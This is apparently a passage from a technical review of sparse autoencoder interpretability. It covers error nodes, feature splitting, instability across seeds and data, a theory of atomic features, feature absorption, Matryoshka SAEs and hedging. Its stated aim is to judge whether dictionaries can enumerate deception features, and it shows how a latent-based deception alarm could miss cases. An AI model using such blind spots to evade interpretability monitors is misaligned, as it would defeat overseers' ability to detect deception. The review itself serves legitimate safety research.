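Each latent becomes a node in a graph of the model's computation, with value $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, and the error becomes a node too. Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing work does something similar with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs trained to imitate what a model's feed-forward layers compute. The result is a "replacement model" built from interpretable parts. It only approximates the original model, so Anthropic's researchers added error nodes to make the outputs match exactly on a given prompt. Because the error nodes guarantee this match,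 it is not evidence that the dictionary is complete.

An error node has no description, so nobody can look up what makes it fire. This matters little if the node has little influence. But according to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a project report from the research programme AI Safety Camp, error nodes often carry a substantial share of the influence in Anthropic's graphs, especially on complex or unusual prompts. The safety argument needs to establish that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, and an influential error node leaves open the possibility that one does.

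The AI Safety Camp team looked at the problem in detail in Gemma 2 2B, using a task from the work on sparse feature circuits. The model reads a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate" and has to continue with a verb that agrees with "girls". To score a circuit, the team replaced every node outside it with that node's average value and measured how far the model still preferred the right verb form:

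$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

The metric $m$ is the model's preference for the right form over the wrong one. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream damaged performance far more than removing those in the attention and feed-forward layers.

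The score was also unreliable on sentences where the full model had no clear preference, because the denominator was close to zero and the ratio could take almost any value. When the team kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the model was confident, the average score of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes dropped from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

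Why the error nodes matter so much is still in dispute. The team hypothesizes that they hold intermediate steps of the computation, which the model spreads over several layers so that no SAE at a single layer can pick them up. A commenter on the report suggested another explanation, based on the split between linear and nonlinear errors by Engels and colleagues. A reconstruction without its error may be unlike the inputs that the later layers normally receive, and adding the error back may only restore normal conditions. One of the team replied with evidence against this. Copying the error nodes from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, pushes the model towards the other verb form, so the errors seem to contain information about the particular sentence. The commenter agreed that this weakens the alternative explanation, though the two could both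 be partly true, and suggested repeating the experiment with the linear and nonlinear errors separately.

Tracing the errors back through the graph has had limited success so far. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error of an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the outputs of SAEs on the components that feed into that layer, but those outputs accounted for at most 10% of the error.

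## How the learned dictionary changes with size, random seed and training data

Anyone training an SAE has to choose its width, a random seed and the training text. The language model's features don't depend on these choices, so the enumeration argument works only if the dictionary doesn't depend much on them either.

### One latent becomes several

In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three in a wider SAE. One fired on letters, one on digits and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "math" latent that splits into "algebra" and "geometry". It then studies splitting on a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word.

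In one SAE for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents, they found no single latent for the letter L. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lower-case l, and another on tokens that start with a capital L. To detect such cases automatically, they trained k-sparse probes, which may use only k latents, and watched how the F1 score changed as k grew. F1 combines precision P, the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right, with recall R, the share of true cases it catches:

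$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose that 80% of L words are in lower case, and that one latent fires on exactly those words and another on exactly the rest. The lower-case latent alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89. With both latents, F1 is 1. In the actual measurements, F1 rose clearly for L when the probe used a second latent, but hardly changed for N. Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by over 0.03, a threshold they chose after looking at cases like L, where the increase was 0.05 to 0.1. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

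The training loss explains why. Suppose a model represents a dog as the sum of a "pet" direction and a "dog" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE with a latent for each direction needs two values of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The same is true for cats, so the loss is lower with a "pet dog" latent and a "pet cat" latent than with separate latents for pets, dogs and cats. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proved that when an ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty is optimal, none of its latents fires only while another is firing. Such a dictionary can't contain both a latent for all pets and a latent for dogs, so a missing "pet" latent isn't evidence that the model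 lacks a feature for pets.

Splitting is not always harmful. Chanin and colleagues point out that both L latents are easy to find, and that some purposes call for one latent for the letter while others call for two. Someone searching the larger dictionary only has to combine the split latents. Problems arise when a general latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, which is feature absorption, or when the larger dictionary contains something that the smaller one missed entirely.

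### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for features that sparse autoencoders miss. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller parts).

SAE stitching adds the contribution of a latent from a wide SAE to a narrow SAE's reconstruction. If the squared error falls, the latent carries information that the narrow SAE lacked. If the error rises, the narrow SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now contains it twice. Suppose an activation has a component of 2.0 along some direction and the narrow SAE supplies 1.8. Adding a latent from the wide SAE that supplies another 1.9 raises the error from 0.2 to 1.7.

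Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they used cosine similarity to predict which latents from a wider SAE would improve a narrower one. In GPT-2, adding a latent usually reduced the narrower SAE's error if the latent's cosine similarity with every latent already there was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 met this condition and were counted as novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On tokens where this latent fires, the smallest SAE's error is 0.59 above its usual level, while the second-smallest SAE's error is 0.29 above its own.

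The other latents are replacements, which cover much the same ground as latents in the narrower SAE. Adding them to that SAE increases its error, but substituting them for their counterparts usually reduces it. By adding the novel latents and then swapping in groups of replacements, Leask and colleagues moved step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288, and the error fell on average at every stage.

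So narrow SAEs are incomplete. The experiment can't rule out that a very wide SAE would be complete, but the GPT-2 SAEs showed no sign of reaching that point. The last doubling, to 98,304 latents, still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14.

### Breaking latents into parts

Some replacement latents each resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, which suggests that latents had merged as well as split. Leask and colleagues illustrate merging with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine-latent dictionary, although it has no separate latent for "blue" or "square".

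"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" looks for latents that combine several concepts by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. In the paper's main example, a meta-SAE trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE learned a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents" and reconstructed each direction from an average of four. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

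The decompositions carry information about the latents. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the listed parts leave out much of what makes each latent distinct.

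The meta-SAE shows that the Einstein latent's direction is roughly a sum of others, but it doesn't show that the model computes with the parts instead of the whole. The latent could still be atomic in the model's computation. For example, the model could use a single Einstein feature to recall facts about Einstein, and that feature's direction could lean towards the directions for science and Germany because the concepts are related. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task.

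### Different seeds

Unlike width, the random seed has no obvious connection to how fine-grained a dictionary is. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. Because an SAE's latents come in no particular order, they matched the latents of each pair using the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent exactly one partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

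Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained with different random seeds on 8 billion tokens at a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The proportion of latents unique to one SAE falls slowly as more seeds are added. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

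The unshared latents had worse descriptions on average, but many were interpretable. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model that used the description to predict where the latent fired scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect that the country-name latent was missing.

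Paulo and Belrose found that overlap rose with longer training but fell when they made the SAE wider or allowed more active latents. They concluded that SAEs diverge with scale and that a dictionary is better seen as a useful way to divide up the activations than as a list of what the model uses. The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied accounts for much of the disagreement among the most important latents, but little of the disagreement among the others.

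### Unstable latents in stable regions

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across training runs, which a single overall percentage can't show. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original latent's. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also required the encoder directions to match and used wider SAEs on other models.

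The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They were also more superficial, with the word "substring" appearing in 39% of their automatic descriptions and 11% of those for stable latents. Removing unstable latents affected the reconstruction and the model's loss much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than offset their lower firing rate.

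The directions of the unstable latents were still concentrated in a part of the activation space that was much the same from run to run. The main axes of variation among one SAE's unstable latents described another SAE's unstable latents almost as well. One possible reason is that many features lie in a space with too few dimensions to keep them separate. In a plane, for instance, any two directions that aren't parallel can serve as axes, so an SAE has many ways to divide it up.

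One experiment used synthetic data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs still recovered the plane itself.

In GPT-2, the recurring region is much larger than a plane. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents spread over 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their directions in one SAE did almost as well on another, which is better evidence that the region recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues present the mechanism as a sufficient explanation and don't claim that it accounts for every unstable latent.

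A stable region is less useful than a stable direction to someone who wants a list of features, because nobody can look up what a region with hundreds of dimensions represents. The small effect on average loss is also only partly reassuring, because a feature that matters in one conversation in a million hardly affects the average.

Some kinds of SAE are far more consistent than others. These are the results for GPT-2 at similar sparsity:

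| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |

The most consistent type of SAE is also the least accurate. Pooling latents from several runs offers a way around this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates from such a pool, built a new SAE from the latents most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. Its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary SAE. Longer training alone did not eliminate unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

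### The amount and kind of training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million tokens when measured by the loss-recovered score, which makes poor SAEs look better than they are.

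The latents took much longer to stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues applied Paulo and Belrose's matching test to BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2.2% passed the full test, which also requires both cosine similarities to be above 0.7. At 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%. ReLU SAEs had higher pass rates, at 28% with the smallest token budget and 47% with 50 million tokens.

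An agreed match between two latents means little if their cosine similarity is low. In one such pair, the latent from the small-budget SAE fired on the word "average" and nearby statistics, while the other fired on mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. In a pair with high cosine similarities, both latents fired on comparative adjectives and adverbs. Two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. If so, runs with different seeds would probably agree even less.

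They also proved that an SAE trained on a sample of the data approaches the full-data dictionary as the sample grows. The proof assumes that there is only one best dictionary and that training finds it, which the experiments with different random seeds call into question.

The learned dictionary depends on the kind of training text as well as the amount. Dorrell derived conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy, and found that real SAEs meet them on their training data but increasingly fail them as the data becomes less similar. An SAE trained on web pages, for example, may not divide up a model's activations as well when the model is writing code.

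### A theory with a unique list

All this seems to count against the idea that a model has one true set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that it doesn't have to. They take the linear representation hypothesis literally and write the model's vector for a text x as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Each $a_i$ is a fixed direction, and $z_i(x)$, which is never negative, is the strength with which it is present. Peng and colleagues call these M features atoms. They assume that at most K atoms are active on any text, and that the directions differ enough for the strengths to be recoverable from f(x). With A as the matrix whose columns are the atoms' directions, and γ as some positive constant, the second assumption is

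$$\|A v\| \ge \gamma \|v\| \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries}$$

This means that two different codes with K active atoms can't produce the same vector. If they did, their difference v would have at most 2K nonzero entries, and Av would be zero. But by the inequality, v must then be zero, so the codes are identical.

The uniqueness theorem needs one more assumption, called richness. For every set of K atoms, their strengths must vary so freely across texts that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains all the combinations. Now take any rival dictionary that satisfies the same kind of inequality, has m directions with at most k active, and rebuilds every f(x) exactly. The theorem has three parts:

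- k can't be less than K, so no exact description is sparser than the atoms.
- If m = M and k = K, the rival is the atomic dictionary in a different order.
- If m < M, then k is at least 2K.

If texts need up to 50 atoms, for example, then a dictionary with even one direction fewer than the atoms must sometimes use 100.

The theorem does not cover the nine coloured shapes of Leask and colleagues, where each colour and shape is either fully present or absent, which violates the richness assumption. Their dictionary can therefore be sparser than the six basic features and still exact. If "blue" and "square" varied in strength independently, a single "blue square" direction could not reproduce a weak "blue" together with a strong "square". Whether the theorem applies to a real model therefore depends on whether the model's features vary in this way.

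The theorem doesn't show that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could read such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the hypothesis it follows from.

### The recovery principle

Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom, and they only approximate the activations. The recovery principle covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which atom i is active, and number the atoms from the most to the least common. An SAE of width m has room for the first m, and the rest have a combined prevalence of

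$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

According to the theorem, the SAE recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and that some latent fires on nearly the same texts. The constant C depends on how close the match must be, but not on m or M. Widening the SAE lowers T(m), so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms and still covers every atom it covered before.

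The guarantee requires strong assumptions. Exactly K atoms must be active on every text, and no atom can appear almost only alongside a particular other atom. The distribution of the atoms' strengths must have no gaps or heavy concentrations. The SAE must be allowed to use K latents at a time, and training must bring its error within a constant factor of the best possible. The guarantee is also weak. If prevalence falls with the square of an atom's rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only like the square root of m, so making an SAE 16 times as wide only quadruples that number. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the guaranteed number.

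A further theorem allows for hierarchies, in which a parent atom is active whenever one of its children is. It implies that a parent latent that disappears through splitting should come back when the SAE is wide enough. In the pets example, an SAE with only one latent available for pets will use it for pets in general. With two, it will learn "pet dog" and "pet cat" and lose the general latent. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat".

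### Three tests

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, for uses such as search. The training set had about 90 million of these vectors.

If the theory is right, many latents in a small SAE should have a counterpart in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 at all five larger widths. These shares were lower for SAEs of other widths. At width 32,768, they were 49% for Gemini and 39% for Nemotron, even though those latents needed matches in only two larger SAEs. As the theory predicted, the latents that had matches at every larger width were mostly the common ones.

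The theory also implies that SAEs trained on different texts should share latents for what the texts have in common. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, and any two SAEs shared between 26 and 59% of their latents. When they used principal component analysis instead, at most 15% of the directions matched, and usually about 1%. Eight of the ten pairs of collections have some datasets in common, which probably raises the overlap between SAEs, but principal components could benefit from the same shared data.

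For the prediction about parents and children, they used labels with a known hierarchy: the first one or two letters of a word, the country and continent of a city, and the taxonomy of living things. At every level of all three, the best single latent matched the labels most closely at one of the two largest widths. In a few cases, a lost parent really did return. The table gives the share of words with each beginning on which the Gemini SAE's latent for the letter "a" fired:

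| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of these words instead of the general latent. The widest SAE also had separate latents, but its general latent again activated on nearly all of the words.

### How far the theory reaches

The number of active latents explains the return of "a" more simply than width does. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents in the small SAEs and 128 in the two largest. When they allowed more in the small ones as well, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from sparsity that is too tight, which fits the finding of Chanin and colleagues that sparser SAEs split letters more often. Tight sparsity could also explain the Einstein latent. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues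 grew 128 times wider while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. If that was too few active latents, Peng and colleagues would expect latents to merge.

Allowing more active latents does not always improve persistence. At width 4,096, raising the number from 32 to 128 reduced the share of persistent latents from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron. The theorem requires exactly K active latents, and nobody knows K for a real model.

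Embedding models are also an easier case for this kind of theory than language models, which are the case that matters for safety. An embedding vector summarizes a finished text, while a language model's residual stream also carries intermediate results that later layers need. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

The theory does not remove the disagreement between seeds either. When three of the Gemini SAEs were retrained with new seeds, 92% of latents matched at width 512, 87% at 4,096, but only 54% at 32,768. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only atoms that are common compared with everything the SAE leaves out. But that condition also limits how much the theory supports the enumeration argument, because a feature for some rare kind of deception would be among the last the guarantee covers.

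Dorrell's analysis, by contrast, implies that widening a dictionary with an L1 penalty keeps refining the categories until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. The two results don't contradict each other, because Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents and consider SAEs with fewer latents than there are atoms, while Dorrell's limit applies to dictionaries of an unrealistic width, about 500 billion latents for a million activations. But if Peng and colleagues are right, the new latents in a wider SAE add rarer atoms to a list that is already partly correct, whereas on Dorrell's account they may only divide the same data more finely.

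## Feature absorption: why a latent misses cases it seems to cover

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent still fires on most of the right tokens. It fails to fire only where a more specific latent fires instead. The Arabic-script latent in "Towards Monosemanticity", which missed some instances of "al-", may be an early example.

### A cheaper code for two features

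Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four features, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. At first the features occurred independently, one on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, and an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. Then they changed one thing, making one of the rarer features (the child) occur only with the common one (the parent), just as the word "short" occurs only with the feature "starts with S". The SAE still recovered the other two features, but the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present.

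The reason is the sparsity penalty. At least two codes reconstruct every input perfectly, and one of them is cheaper:

| Features present | Share of inputs | Separate code (parent latent, child latent) | Absorbed code (parent latent, child latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the absorbed code, the child's latent points halfway between the two features, as the "pet dog" latent did, so its value is √2. The average L1 penalties are

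$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.271$$

The absorbed code reconstructs the input equally well with fewer active latents, so it has a lower training loss. The encoder keeps the parent's latent inactive when both features are present by subtracting the child from the parent, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. The latent's decoder direction is still the parent's direction, so nobody would spot the problem by looking at the dictionary alone.

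Chanin and colleagues also proved a more general result. Let δ be the share of the parent's direction that the child's latent takes over, from 0 for separate codes to 1 for full absorption. Reconstruction is perfect at every δ, and the average L1 penalty of the two latents is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{parent only}}$$

This falls steadily as δ rises, provided the child ever occurs. With the toy model's frequencies, it goes from 0.30 to 0.25. It ends below 0.271 because the proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, so a smaller latent value is enough. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, repeat the argument with directions of length 1 and reach the same result. They extend it to TopK, where the absorbed code uses one active latent instead of two, which frees the other to reduce error elsewhere.

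The proof compares codes within only one family, so it doesn't establish that full absorption is the best code overall or that training will find it, although training did find it in the toy model. Dorrell's theorem also counts against the separate code, because it rules out latents that fire only while another is firing, as the child's latent does in that code.

Partial absorption occurs when the parent feature varies in strength or the child sometimes appears without it. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, its latent fired at only 0.22 on an input with both features at full strength, and not at all when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both.

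### The missing word "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied a real case in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They also trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word's token. In one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81.

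Latent 6510 did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could name its first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does when active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

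To test whether the model uses what latent 1085 adds, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the right letter fell relative to its average score for the other 25. They added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that only the ablation could change the output. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered the relative score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

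Latent 1085 presumably also carries the meaning of "short", which could have explained the large effect of ablating it. To test this, the researchers removed the component along the S probe from the latent's direction and repeated the ablation, and the large effect disappeared. The model was therefore relying on the "starts with S" information that latent 1085 had absorbed.

### How often latents absorb features

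To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a procedure:

1. Use k-sparse probes to find the main latent for a letter, or several latents if the letter has split.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those words.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.

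The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would have worked about as well.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds released by others. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, but showed no clear pattern across layers. It also appeared in SAEs trained for the paper on small Qwen and Llama models, with either an L1 penalty or TopK.

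No SAE's best single latents matched the linear probes on F1. At a low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and at a high L0 the reverse was true. The best average scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest L0. Choosing a different SAE from the collection therefore would not have avoided the problem.

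The absorption rate probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly instead of not at all. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating latents at the word's position has little effect.

Later versions drop the ablation and measure how much each latent contributes to the activation's projection onto the probe direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses two such measures. One counts only full absorption, where the main latents are silent and another latent contributes at least 40% of the projection. The other also counts partial absorption. The paper also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts. These measures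 cover more cases, but they no longer provide evidence that the model uses the absorbed direction.

### A silent latent is weak evidence

Suppose a safety team finds a latent that fires on deceptive text and uses it as an alarm. The dictionary may also contain a latent for a specific kind of deception, such as fake invoices. If the invoice latent has absorbed the general deception direction, the alarm will miss fake invoices. Partial absorption can have the same result, because the general latent may fire too weakly to reach the alarm's threshold. This contradicts the third premise of the enumeration argument, that each latent fires whenever its concept is present. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn against treating an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent.

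Researchers mostly check a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. This tests the latent's precision but not its recall, so it would not reveal the cases the latent misses. Chanin and colleagues could find the S words their latent missed because they had a probe trained on labelled examples. Anyone who has such a probe for deception could use it as the alarm instead of the latent.

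The SAE still retains the information. In the toy model, the parent's decoder direction stays correct, so projecting the whole reconstruction onto it would catch every case the parent's latent misses. This measurement would be noisier in a real model, because other features overlap with that direction. Chanin and colleagues suggest another use of the toy result, looking for latents whose encoder and decoder directions don't match, although absorption may not be the only cause.

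It is unclear how well the spelling results carry over to concepts such as deception. The word "short" always starts with S, while few concepts that matter for safety form such a strict hierarchy. However, first letters are easy to label, so researchers can find the cases a latent misses. With a vague concept, they might not know which cases the latent should have covered.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known repair makes the general latents do their job without help from the specific ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The smallest contains the first 2,048 latents, the next contains the first 6,144, and so on up to the full 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and training adds up their errors:

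$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only.

The earlier toy model shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room only for the parent's latent. When both features are present and that latent fires, the dictionary misses only the child, and its squared error is 1. If the latent doesn't fire because a specific latent outside the dictionary represents the parent instead, the dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. An ordinary SAE has no inner dictionary, so its loss doesn't include this extra error.

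Bussmann and colleagues first compared ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for Lily and Sue, as well as a latent for female names that still fired on both.

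They then trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with SAEs of six other types. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs also did better on tests of whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts unaffected. On most measures they held steady or improved as width rose from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other types often got worse. However, their reconstructions were slightly less accurate, and they took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0, splicing them into the model raised its loss about as much as splicing in the other SAEs did. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that absorption is an artefact of the training objective, not a fundamental limit.

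### Feature hedging

Matryoshka training has a less visible drawback. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) took a parent and child with the same frequencies as before, but gave the SAE only one latent. The latent learned a mixture in which the child's component was about a quarter as large as the parent's, whereas ideally it would represent only the parent.

A short calculation for a latent that reads and writes a single direction, with no biases, gives almost the same mixture. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child on the 5% of inputs where both are present, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting it towards the child makes the reconstruction better on those inputs and slightly worse on the 20% where the parent is alone. The best tilt makes the child's component 0.24 times the parent's and reduces the error to about 0.038.

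A heavier sparsity penalty doesn't prevent hedging in a hierarchy, because the parent's latent already fires whenever the child is present. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. If two features tend to occur together, the latent for one picks up some of the other, although a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent this when the correlation is weak. If they tend not to occur together, the latent picks up a negative component of the other feature, and the penalty doesn't prevent that.

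Hedging and absorption differ in almost every respect:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| Worse in | Wider SAEs | Narrower SAEs |
| Relation between features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Effect on the latent | Misses some cases | Mixes in other features |

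To detect hedging in a real SAE, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to one they had trained and continued training it. They also trained a copy without the extra latents on the same tokens. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. Absorption should not affect the result, because it changes a general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

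On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined with width but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. In one case, the new latent responded to links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use, so it had probably included part of the stylesheet feature.

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so they hedge. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic data with known features, reproduces the good probing results and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. When *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared four types of SAE on this benchmark, Matryoshka latents matched the true features worst. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka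 and 0.64 for TopK.

Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder, and absorption subtracts it, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the SAE nearly perfect.

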